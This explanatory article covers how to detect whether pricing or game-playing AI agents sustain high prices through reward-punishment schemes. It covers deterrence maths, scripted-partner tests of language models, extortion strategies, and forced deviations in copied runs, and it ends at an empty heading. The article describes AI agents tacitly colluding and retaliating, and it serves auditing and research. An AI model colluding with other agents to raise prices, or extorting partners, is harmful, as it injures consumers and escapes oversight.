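# Detecting reward-punishment strategies in multi-agent transcripts and behaviour logs

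## What a punishment strategy is and why outcomes do not reveal one

A reward-punishment strategy is a rule for playing the same game repeatedly with the same partner. The player cooperates while the partner cooperates, and responds to a defection with play that leaves the defector worse off than if it had kept cooperating. Economists use the idea to explain how rival firms can keep prices high without a contract. Firms now also delegate prices, bids and trades to software agents that learn from experience, and these agents sometimes settle on prices well above the competitive level. A record of their prices is often not enough to tell whether the prices stay high because each agent would punish the other for undercutting.

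A high price "is not, per se, genuine proof of collusion", according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). As the paper and most economists use the term, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason not to undercut. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) instead uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, since the price is what harms consumers. But *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) points out that the mechanism matters for the remedy, since an enforced cartel calls for a different response than prices that stay high because the agents misread their market.

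### Three ways to punish

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The course chapter *Repeated Games* uses the same payoffs for two firms that bid high or low. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both players defect and earn 1.

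Repetition gives each player a way to respond to what the other did earlier. Future payoffs count for less than present ones, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 for each period of delay. One can also read δ as the probability that the game continues for another round. A strategy in the repeated game specifies an action after every possible history, including histories that never come about. Histories that occur in ordinary play are on-path; those that arise only if someone deviates from the established pattern are off-path. Three strategies recur throughout the literature:

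- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever.
- A T-period punishment answers a defection with T periods of defection, then returns to cooperation.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first period and afterwards copies the other player's last move.

Grim trigger is the prisoner's-dilemma version of a general construction from Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). After any deviation, all players permanently revert to what they would do in a one-shot game.

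### The deterrence condition

Suppose both players are cooperating and one of them considers defecting. Write g for what it gains in the period of the deviation, ℓ for what it loses in each period of punishment compared with continued cooperation, and T for the length of the punishment. The deviation does not pay if

g ≤ ℓ × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, g is 5 − 3 = 2. If a partner will defect for T periods regardless, the best reply is to defect too and earn 1 instead of 3 each period, so ℓ is also 2. Since g and ℓ are equal, the condition holds exactly when the discount factors over the punishment add up to at least 1.

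Under grim trigger the punishment never ends, so the sum is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 at δ = 0.5. Two periods of punishment need δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least about 0.62. Three periods need about 0.54. A single period would need δ = 1, so it never deters a player who discounts the future at all. Osborne (2017) derives the grim-trigger and two-period thresholds in *ECO316* from payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, where the gain and the loss are again equal.

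Tit-for-tat can deter defection even though it looks like a one-period punishment, because the deviator controls how long the punishment lasts. If the deviator keeps defecting, so does its partner, and the calculation is the same as for grim trigger. To restore cooperation, the deviator has to cooperate once while its partner defects, earning 0 in that period instead of 3. The condition for deterring this second plan is 2 ≤ 3δ, so tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least two thirds. The same method gives one half with the lower payoffs in Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, because the threshold depends on the payoffs.

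A threat can satisfy the deterrence condition even if the punisher would rather not carry it out. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0. When δ exceeds two thirds, the injured player would do better to ignore the defection and return to earning 3 each round. Theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply after every history, including histories that equilibrium play never reaches. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) showed that a simple profile can sustain any path of play that some such equilibrium can sustain. A simple profile consists of one prescribed path and one punishment for each player. Any deviation by a player, including from its own punishment, starts that player's punishment from the beginning.

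Abreu's result implies that a punishment need not be proportional to the deviation, so an investigator cannot assume that a larger price cut will draw a harsher response. The rule may also react to things other than defections. Following Friedman and Abreu, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) requires that the response make departures from a prescribed path unprofitable and that carrying it out be optimal given the scheme. Tran and Yu use a weaker test, counting any response as enforcement if it is more aggressive than a non-punishing rival's and the deviation loses money, whatever rule produced it.

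### The pricing game

Most experiments on learned collusion replace the two moves of the prisoner's dilemma with a range of prices. Calvano and colleagues set the pattern, and their demand model has since become the standard benchmark in this literature, according to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026). Two firms sell similar but not identical products and set prices simultaneously in every period. Firm i sells

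qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

and earns (pᵢ − c) × qᵢ. The quality of each product is a = 2, the cost of a unit is c = 1, and μ = 0.25 governs how readily customers switch: the closer μ is to zero, the more nearly the products are perfect substitutes. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the Nash price, about 1.47, neither firm can raise its profit in a single period by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, the firms' joint profit is as large as possible. The formula gives these profits:

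| Situation | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Firm cuts to 1.65, rival stays at the monopoly price | 0.41 | 0.19 |

This game has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. A cut to 1.65, close to the most profitable one available, gains about 0.074 for one period, and each later period at Nash prices loses about 0.115. Grim trigger therefore deters the cut from a δ of about 0.4, the figure Calvano and colleagues also give. Because the loss per period exceeds the gain, even one period at the Nash price is enough once δ passes roughly 0.65, and their baseline δ is 0.95. So a brief and fairly mild response can deter a cut in this game, although a one-period punishment never deters defection in the prisoner's dilemma above.

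Researchers summarise where play ends up with an index:

profit index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

The price index has the same form, with prices in place of profits. Both indices are 0 at Nash and 1 at monopoly, but they can differ considerably at other prices because profit changes very little near the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.78, the price index is 0.68 and the profit index is 0.87. If both charge 2.00, the price index is 1.17, above the monopoly level, while the profit index is 0.96. Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents, which keep a table of estimated values for each price in each situation and update it from experience. The average profit index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide grid of learning settings. These results establish that prices were high, but neither index measures what would have happened after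 a price cut.

### The same log from different strategies

A log of a thousand rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players cooperate every time could come from two grim-trigger players, two unconditional cooperators, or one of each. A defector would earn 5 in every round against an unconditional cooperator, but against grim trigger would earn 5 once and then at most 1 per round. Of the three pairs, only the two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, provided the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. In the mixed pair, Osborne notes, unconditional cooperation is a good reply to grim trigger, but grim trigger is a poor reply to unconditional cooperation, because a player could defect against an unconditional cooperator forever without being punished.

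A longer log does not help distinguish two strategies if they prescribe the same actions at every history it contains. The probability of a log under a hypothesized strategy depends only on what that strategy prescribes at those histories. The likelihood ratio between the two strategies is therefore exactly 1, however many rounds the log covers, and the investigator's odds do not change. The log can help distinguish them only when something pushes play off its usual path to a history where they differ, such as an error, exploration or a change in demand that a rival mistakes for cheating.

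Theory rules out almost none of the candidates, as Rasmusen (1992) proved in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*. If players are patient enough, any finite sequence of moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can arise from some subgame-perfect equilibrium. In that equilibrium, players follow the observed sequence and then move to a good equilibrium if everyone complied. If anyone departs from the sequence, they move immediately and permanently to a bad equilibrium. The reward comes after the record ends and the punishment never happens, so even a log full of defections is compatible with a punishment scheme.

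This problem is worse in real markets. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso observe that market data cover only the on-path behaviour of one particular grouping of algorithms. The analyst can't see how an algorithm would respond to a deviation nobody made, or how it would behave against a different partner.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to punishment is a fixed habit. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against copies of itself, and it learned to charge its cost plus half a unit whatever its rival did. In the standard game this comes to 1.50, almost exactly the competitive price. When they multiplied all money amounts by ten, the model still added half a unit, and its price index fell to −0.94. The index for this rule therefore depends on the units of money. A model that always charged double its cost would look like part of a cartel, even if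 it also ignored its rival.

Ordinary best response can account for apparent retaliation. When one firm cuts its price, the other's most profitable price falls too, so a firm that cares only about current profit will match part of the cut. Tran and Yu put this best-response baseline at 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Dorner (2021) argues that a firm that cuts below its own short-run optimum is giving up profit to hurt its rival, which makes sense only as part of a longer plan, whereas a firm that merely moves to that optimum is competing. He concedes that moving to the optimum still discourages undercutting a little and may sometimes be enough to sustain high prices. But best response does not explain how prices got high in the first place, because two firms that did nothing else would settle at the Nash price.

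High prices can also be an artefact of learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses the standard terms, calling collusion genuine when a reward-punishment scheme sustains it and spurious when the algorithms have merely failed to learn that undercutting would pay. Calvano and colleagues cite an early example, a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms with no memory and no concern for the future held back output even more than firms that could have punished one another. The firms without memory had no means of punishing, so their apparent collusion was probably a failure to learn. Later work found other ways this can happen. For example, identical algorithms that experiment in lockstep never find out what one of them would earn by undercutting alone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest calling the result a self-confirming equilibrium,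 in which each agent's beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but are never tested on anything else.

Calvano and colleagues probably oversimplify when they treat high prices as the result of either a punishment scheme or a failure to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) analyses a market in which one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single price would have done against the rival's actual prices. A second seller then optimises against that algorithm. Even if the second seller can choose only among fixed distributions of prices that ignore the rival, both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue. For a stricter class of no-regret algorithms, some such pairs are in Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller would gain by switching to any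 other algorithm. The model assumes that total demand does not shrink as prices rise, which favours high prices, but it shows that high prices without threats need not mean that a seller has made a mistake.

An agent that has been deterred by punishment but does not punish others is the hardest case to distinguish from an enforcer. It keeps its price up because it has learned that undercutting brings retaliation, and it may never have had occasion to retaliate itself. Tran and Yu produced such agents by training Qwen3-0.6B against a tit-for-tat partner. They trained others against a partner that kept undercutting, and these learned to match its cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds charged twice their cost in nearly every period, with price indices of 1.17 and 1.16 and the same profit index, 0.96. They differed only when the researchers forced one firm in each pair to cut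 its price by 10%. In the deterred pairs, the other firm did not respond and the cut was profitable, so neither firm had been enforcing the high prices. In the matching pairs, the other firm matched the cut in full and the cut lost money. Even this enforcement was fragile, appearing in four of nine training runs.

### Four kinds of access

An investigator's ability to exclude these explanations depends largely on the available evidence. A competition authority usually starts with logs, which record prices, bids or moves and perhaps profits. Logs support statistical inference about strategies, but only to the extent that play happened to deviate from its usual path.

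Language-model agents also leave transcripts, which contain their reasoning, their notes to themselves and their messages to one another. A transcript may include mentions of retaliation that never took place, which a price log cannot. But it only records what the agent wrote, and the agent may act on something else.

A run that can be copied is much more useful, because the investigator can restore a saved state, change one action and compare the two continuations to observe off-path behaviour. Few deployed systems allow this. Tran and Yu suggest using a sandbox replica of the market or comparing deviations across matched markets instead, though with wider error margins.

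Finally, an investigator may have the agent itself, as a value table or model weights. With learning switched off, the agent's policy is fixed, and the investigator can test it repeatedly in any situation. For a Q-learning agent in the standard pricing game, the whole strategy is a list of 225 entries, one for each pair of last-period prices, so the investigator can read off its response to every possible price cut. A language model has no such list, but its weights give access to its internal activations. Researchers can use these to train a probe, a small classifier meant to detect a property such as an expectation of retaliation.

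## Playing an agent against scripted partners

An investigator who can run an agent but not inspect its internals can still create histories that never occur in ordinary play. They can replace the agent's usual partner with a short program that defects on schedule, then count how often the agent cooperates after each kind of round. Testing a language model this way requires only a prompt containing the rules and the history of play, so researchers can test commercial models without access to their weights.

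Most studies draw on four partners:

- A partner that always cooperates shows whether the agent exploits someone who never responds.
- A partner that always defects shows whether the agent stops cooperating when cooperation earns it nothing.
- A partner that defects once and then cooperates isolates the response to a single deviation, including how long it lasts.
- A partner that defects at random produces every combination of moves, and chance alone decides when it defects, so its defections cannot be a reaction to the agent.

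A random partner's later moves don't depend on what the agent does, so the agent's best reply is to defect every time. An agent that defects for this reason will look like a habitual defector, even if it would reciprocate with a partner that responds.

### Four probabilities

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. If each outcome is written with the agent's own move first, CD means the agent cooperated and its partner defected. An opening move and the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD describe the strategy completely. Grim trigger needs only one round of memory because once it starts punishing, its own last move is always a defection, and it defects after any round in which it defected, whatever its partner did. Win-stay lose-shift, another standard example, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

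Retaliation is how much more often an agent defects after its partner defects than after its partner cooperates. When the agent cooperated in the previous round, this equals its probability of cooperating after both cooperated (CC) minus its probability of cooperating after only the partner defected (CD). *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, uses this difference.

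A high rate of defection after a partner defects is evidence of retaliation only if the model defects less often after the partner cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models against scripted partners, and some of them against one another. GPT-5 Nano defected after 99.0% of its partners' defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after 95.5%. But GPT-5 Nano also defected after 97.9% of its partners' cooperative moves, compared with 7.2% for Claude. The difference between the two rates is about 1 percentage point for GPT-5 Nano and 88 for Claude, so only Claude was responding to what its partner did.

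Four more measures describe the response. Delay is the number of rounds before it starts, and duration is how long it lasts. Severity is how much payoff the partner loses per round because of it. Forgiveness is the probability that the agent cooperates after DC, when it has been punishing and the partner has gone back to cooperating. The table applies these measures to a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which the partner defects only in round 3.

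| Strategy | Cooperates after CC, CD, DC, DD | Retaliation | Delay | Severity | Duration | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 round | 3 points | 1 round | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 round | 3 points | 7 rounds | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 round | 3 points | 7 rounds | 0 |
| Habitual defector | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

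Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift respond identically to a partner that defects once and then resumes cooperating. Win-stay lose-shift earns 5 when it first defects against the cooperating partner, so it keeps defecting. Telling the two apart requires a partner that keeps defecting, because grim trigger then defects every round while win-stay lose-shift alternates between defecting and cooperating. The distinction matters in practice because *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) classified 34.1% of GPT-4o's play as win-stay lose-shift, more than any other strategy.

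Ignoring the agent's own last move can hide retaliation altogether. Against a random partner, win-stay lose-shift cooperates half the time after a cooperation and half the time after a defection, whatever the partner's defection rate. Its measured retaliation is therefore zero, although it always defects in response to a defection that interrupts mutual cooperation. Affonso's rates condition only on the partner's last move, so they can miss retaliation in the same way. LLaMA 3.3 70B, for example, cooperated after 14.3% of cooperative moves and 22.2% of defections by its partner. Affonso says this pattern matches no known heuristic, but a noisy win-stay lose-shift player that was defecting most of the time would produce it.

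Before language models, researchers studied reciprocity in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed their agent to reciprocate. It learned both a cooperative and a defecting policy, and when a partner cheated, it defected for long enough to cancel the partner's gain. Foerster and colleagues (2018) had agents consider how their moves would affect what their partner learned, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma these agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues (2019) rewarded some agents for matching how well others treated them.

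### Unforgiving, forgiving and reluctant models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. The table gives the share of rounds in which each of three models they tested defected. The first three rows give the shares the rules prescribe.

| Player | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner defects in round 1 only | Copy of itself |
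|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

When GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played against a copy of itself, both cooperated in every round, so their logs were identical. Their behaviour differed against scripted partners. Llama 2 kept cooperating whatever its partner did, while GPT-4 matched grim trigger against every partner, never cooperating again after its partner defected once.

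Whether GPT-4 was punishing its partner is less clear. Once the partner had gone back to cooperating, defecting earned GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from the start, which looks more like opportunism than retaliation. But GPT-4 passed up the same extra points against the partner that always cooperated, and it resumed cooperating when the researchers mentioned that partners can make mistakes. The partner's early defection did change GPT-4's behaviour, but the motive could have been opportunism or retaliation. The announced length of the game adds to the ambiguity, since constant defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last.

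A test is cleaner when the agent must pay to punish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told each model that it had given a partner 50 points and received nothing back. The model could then pay 6 points to take 30 from the partner. GPT-4o paid in 13 of 100 trials, and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, paid in 4. When the victim was a third party, GPT-4o paid in 98 trials and o1 in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its ordinary counterpart in both games. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished less than their ordinary counterparts when they were the victims, but more when they were onlookers.

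These were single encounters, so punishment could not deter the partner from repeating the behaviour. They measure how willing a model is to give up some of its own payoff to punish, and this varied widely with the situation. GPT-4o almost always punished on a stranger's behalf but rarely on its own behalf. A low punishment rate also does not indicate a generous model. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 trials, compared with 95 for GPT-4o.

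In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) used random partners over 100 rounds and found much more forgiveness than Akata and colleagues had. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly overlooked defections from a partner that defected less than about 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the partner never defected, in which case it cooperated almost always. Fontana and colleagues found that grim trigger described Llama 3 best, but their games offer limited evidence for it. Against a partner that defects 30% of the time, a grim-trigger player cooperates for about three rounds and then defects in all the rest, just as a habitual defector would.

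How much of the game history researchers give a model also affects how forgiving it appears. Given the full record of a game against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds but was cooperating fully again after round 50. When given only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues therefore used the ten-round window in their main experiments.

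### Newer models

The closest replication on newer models is Affonso's, which played them against 13 scripted strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated after more than 90% of their partner's cooperative moves and about 4% of its defections, which Affonso describes as close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after 83.6% of cooperative moves and 0.3% of defections, and Affonso calls it a grudge-holder, consistent with grim trigger. That label is probably too strong, because tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after a defection. Evidence of a grudge would be continued defection after the partner had returned to cooperation, which Affonso's two rates do not measure separately.

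The last round gives a rough check on whether an agent's cooperation depends on what its partner could do in return. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games through round 9 and in none in round 10, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of games in round 10. Affonso takes this as a sign that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. The most capable models played only one game per combination of game and partner, so small differences between them mean little. A defect-once partner gives only one observation per game of how the agent responds to betrayal, so estimating the probability of a given response to within ten percentage points can take about a hundred games.

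Experimenters don't have to announce which round will be the last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave each match a fixed probability of ending after every round and told the models that probability. Google's Gemini models retaliated against defectors and exploited cooperators, while Claude 3 Haiku was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal.

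Jung and colleagues tested smaller open-weight models and found that ordinary instruction-tuned ones seldom retaliated. Reasoning models tended to favour the immediate payoff, which is consistent with Li and Shirado's results on cooperation. But a brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several of these reasoning models reciprocate more. A model that doesn't retaliate under one prompt may well be able to under another.

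### Extortion

An agent can use retaliation to secure an unequal share, as Press and Dyson showed in 2012 for memory-one players. Suppose a player in the usual prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. It retaliates, since it cooperates less often after CD than after CC, but it also defects in about 15% of rounds that follow mutual cooperation. Its partner does best by cooperating every time, which earns the partner about 1.91 a round and the player about 3.73.

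To see why, compare the player's next cooperation probability with its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The changes after the four outcomes are −4/26, −13/26, +7/26 and 0. Now measure each payoff as a surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1. After every outcome,

change = (own surplus − 3 × partner's surplus) / 26.

Over a long game the changes must average out to zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling. So, whatever the partner does,

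own average payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's average payoff − 1).

An investigator can look for this relation by playing the suspect against several partners and plotting its average payoff against each partner's. A constant defector and the extortioner both earn 1. A partner that tosses a fair coin earns 1.52, while the extortioner earns 2.56. Together with the unconditional cooperator's result, these points lie on a line with a slope of 3. Tit-for-tat produces a line with a slope of 1, because its long-run average matches its partner's. Grim trigger doesn't produce a line, because it earns the same as its partner when that partner always cooperates or always defects, but earns about 3 against the coin-tosser's 0.5. The test requires games long enough for the averages to settle and at least three partners, since any two points lie on a line.

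Extortioners are also useful as scripted partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionate ones. Against an extortioner like the one above, the models would have earned more by cooperating fully. They may have been punishing unfair treatment, or they may not have recognised that cooperating would earn them more.

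### When a scripted partner misleads

A scripted partner may be unlike any partner the agent has met. An agent trained against one rival has experienced only the histories that arose with that rival, and a constant defector leads to different ones. The agent's moves in these unfamiliar histories may be left over from early training or, in a language model, may imitate game-theory texts. An agent can therefore retaliate against a crude script even though retaliation plays no part in sustaining cooperation with its real partner. Retaliation may also be too weak to make defection unprofitable. To study this separate question, researchers have run Q-learning agents against nine opponents.

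Wording and units can also affect the result. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma with moves labelled GREEN and BROWN, to make it less likely that a model recognises the game and plays from memory. Akata and colleagues used arbitrary letters, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving under most changes of label, currency and cover story. Neutral labels remove the words "cooperate" and "defect", whose effect inside a model researchers can measure directly, but they leave other cues. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play copies of themselves and multiplied every payoff by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, yet cooperation rates shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models.

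Han and colleagues also found that a model's own last move generally predicted its next one better than its partner's last move did. This inertia can look like a grudge, since an agent that tends to repeat itself will keep defecting after it retaliates once. Data handling can also add defections that no model chose. Han and colleagues record a reply as a defection if they cannot interpret it after three attempts, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a similar rule. When two models play each other, one can then react to a defection that the other never chose.

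Finally, an agent may punish only in some situations. A player that defects only after two defections in a row will look like an unconditional cooperator if its partner defects just once. In the pricing game, an agent might respond to a price cut from the monopoly price but not to the same cut from a lower price. Averaging over a whole game can hide these conditions. An agent that punishes every defection in the first half of a game and none in the second can have the same probability of cooperating after CD as one that tosses a coin each time, even though a partner could defect against the first agent late in the game without being punished.

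## Forcing a deviation in a copied run

A scripted partner can lead play into histories that the agent and its real partner would never reach together. An investigator who can copy a run can avoid this by keeping both agents and changing a single move in the copy. If nothing else differs between the runs with and without the change, any difference in how the other agent then plays must be caused by the changed move.

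### The test on Q-learners

Calvano and colleagues applied this test to 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents in the standard pricing game. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the pair until neither agent's preferred price in any of the 225 situations has changed for 100,000 periods in a row. This takes between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how much the agents explore.
2. Switch off learning and exploration, which leaves each agent with a frozen policy, and start from the prices on which the pair settled.
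3. Override one agent's price for one period. In the main version, the agent cuts to whatever price would earn it the most in that period, given its rival's current price.
4. Let both agents follow their frozen policies again and record their prices.
5. Compare the deviator's discounted profit from the cut onwards with what it would have earned without the cut.

About 36% of the pairs settled into a repeating cycle of prices instead of a constant price. For these pairs, the researchers forced a price cut at every point in the cycle and averaged the results.

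On average, the rival cut its own price in the period after the deviation, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases and lowered the deviator's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady profit earned forever is worth 20 times one period's profit, so the average loss is 0.6 to 0.8 of one period's profit.

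When a pair of firms has settled at a price of 1.78, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.32 a period. A cut to 1.58 raises the deviator's profit by 0.03 for one period. The rival then drops its price by 13%, to about 1.54, the deviator charges roughly the same, and each earns about 0.25. The first period of punishment lowers the deviator's profit by 0.07, more than twice what it gained, and it loses more while prices slowly climb back.

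The rival's price fell by about 13% in this example whether the deviator had cut to 1.74 or to 1.43. After the smaller cut, to 1.74, both prices were therefore lower in the second period than the deviator's forced price had been in the first. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be hard to explain if the agents were mechanically drifting back to a resting point. The deviator also kept its price low once it could set its own price again, even though its rival's last price was still high. Its learned values apparently already reflected the coming price war. These are good reasons to read the response as punishment, although Tran and Yu found that Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raises its own.

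Their finding that larger percentage price cuts by the rival went with higher profits across learning settings (a correlation of 0.76) is also weaker evidence than it looks. The rival tended to drop to about 1.5 to 1.6 whatever its starting price, so a pair that settled on a higher price would show a larger percentage cut even if its punishment were no harsher.

### Variations and looser versions

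How agents respond to a deviation depends on the market, so the recording has to run long enough to capture the full response. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) let Q-learners observe whether demand was high or low before setting their prices. When the agents valued future profits highly, price cuts of every size lost money on average, as in the original test. But after a cut, prices stayed low for a long time, often at the competitive level, and then jumped back to their previous level. A recording that stopped while prices were low would make this temporary punishment look permanent.

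Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a much looser criterion. They studied deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learner's table with a neural network. They forced one agent to charge the Nash price and counted its rival as punishing if the rival lowered its price at any time in the next five steps. This criterion includes no minimum size for the price cut, no comparison with an ordinary best response and no test of whether the cut was profitable.

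A criterion this lenient should overcount punishment, yet Tinoco and colleagues found it in only 2 of 50 runs. That is fairly good evidence that their agents seldom learned to retaliate sharply. It is weaker evidence against mild retaliation, because the agents couldn't make small price cuts. They could choose only 15 markups, spread evenly from 50% below cost to 200% above it, so the smallest possible cut was about 18% of cost.

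A price fall after a deviation can also be one that would have happened anyway. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018), Q-learners set prices in turns. When they had few prices to choose from, they often settled on high prices sustained by reward-punishment strategies. As the number of available prices grew, they more often entered cycles in which prices fell gradually and then jumped back up. If an investigator forces a cut during the gradual fall, the rival's next price will be lower whether or not it is retaliating. The right comparison is with the price the rival would have charged at the same moment without the cut.

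### Comparing two copies

This comparison is necessary even when prices are steady, because language models sample each answer at random. Tran and Yu therefore save a running market and make two copies of it, each with both agents' histories, their notes to themselves and the random seeds for every later draw. They replace one agent's price for a single period in one copy, then run both copies for four to eight more periods. Because the seeds are the same, the models should give identical answers in both copies until the deviation changes what they see.

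The main measure is the rival's response per unit of the cut:

response = (rival's price without the cut − rival's price after the cut) / size of the cut.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and in one copy the researchers make one of them charge 1.63, a 10% cut. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of that copy and 1.81 in the other copy, its response is 0.18/0.18 = 1, a full match.

Part of that response could be ordinary best response. When the rival cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63, the most profitable price falls by about 0.08, from about 1.62 to about 1.54. The baseline for this cut is therefore 0.43 per unit of the rival's price reduction, and only a response clearly above that counts as punishment.

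The test also gives the deviator's gain, which is its discounted profit in the altered copy minus its discounted profit in the unaltered one. Tran and Yu express this gain as a fraction of one period's Nash profit. In the example, the deviator gains 0.18 from the cut if the rival ignores it, gains roughly nothing if the rival follows it at the baseline rate, and loses 0.24 if the rival matches it for one period.

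### Controls

Differences between the copies could come from faults in the copying. To measure this, the researchers ran A/A tests, in which they made two copies and forced no deviation in either. When they ran open-weight models on their own machines, the rival made the same choice in both copies in 94–98% of cases. Through OpenAI's interface, which tries to honour random seeds but doesn't guarantee it, the figure was 23–45%. The average difference between copies was close to zero in both setups, so the interface made the measurements noisier without biasing them.

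Placebos are agents with no way or no reason to collude, such as a trader with no rival or a model told to maximise only its current profit. They help distinguish punishment from a general overreaction to prices. In the pricing game, Qwen3-32B responded to a rival's most profitable cut by 0.51 per unit, more than a best responder would, but it still responded by 0.48 when told that only current profit counted. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to deter price cuts, so the model was probably overreacting to prices in general.

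The researchers also changed the units of the game. Multiplying all money amounts by ten leaves an equilibrium at the same point on the price index, so a change in the index indicates that the agents are following a fixed rule about numbers. The researchers made the same check in the Kyle market, a standard model of trading on private information. Two informed traders know what an asset is worth and place orders, while other people trade at random. A market maker sets the price based on the total of all orders. Large orders move the price against the informed traders, so they would earn more if both ordered less. A larger order here is the equivalent of a price cut.

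In this market, equilibrium orders are proportional to the volume of random trading (the market's depth), so if that volume quadruples, every equilibrium order quadruples too. A pair of Qwen3-8B traders barely changed their orders between a thin market and a deep one. On an index where 0 is Nash and 1 is a cartel, they scored −5.10 in the thin market, which looked extremely competitive, and 1.37 in the deep one, which looked more restrained than a cartel. An index that stays the same is much weaker evidence than one that changes. One pair of agents that had learned only to be deterred kept a price index of 1.17 at both currency scales, although neither would punish the other.

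Positive controls check that the test can detect real punishment. Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the Nash price for one period. It responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money. Traders told to punish also responded clearly when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only the total, random trading often triggered the punishment, and the test detected no significant response to a real deviation. The audit can therefore miss a punisher that cannot clearly see its rival's actions.

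### Results for Q-learners and prompted models

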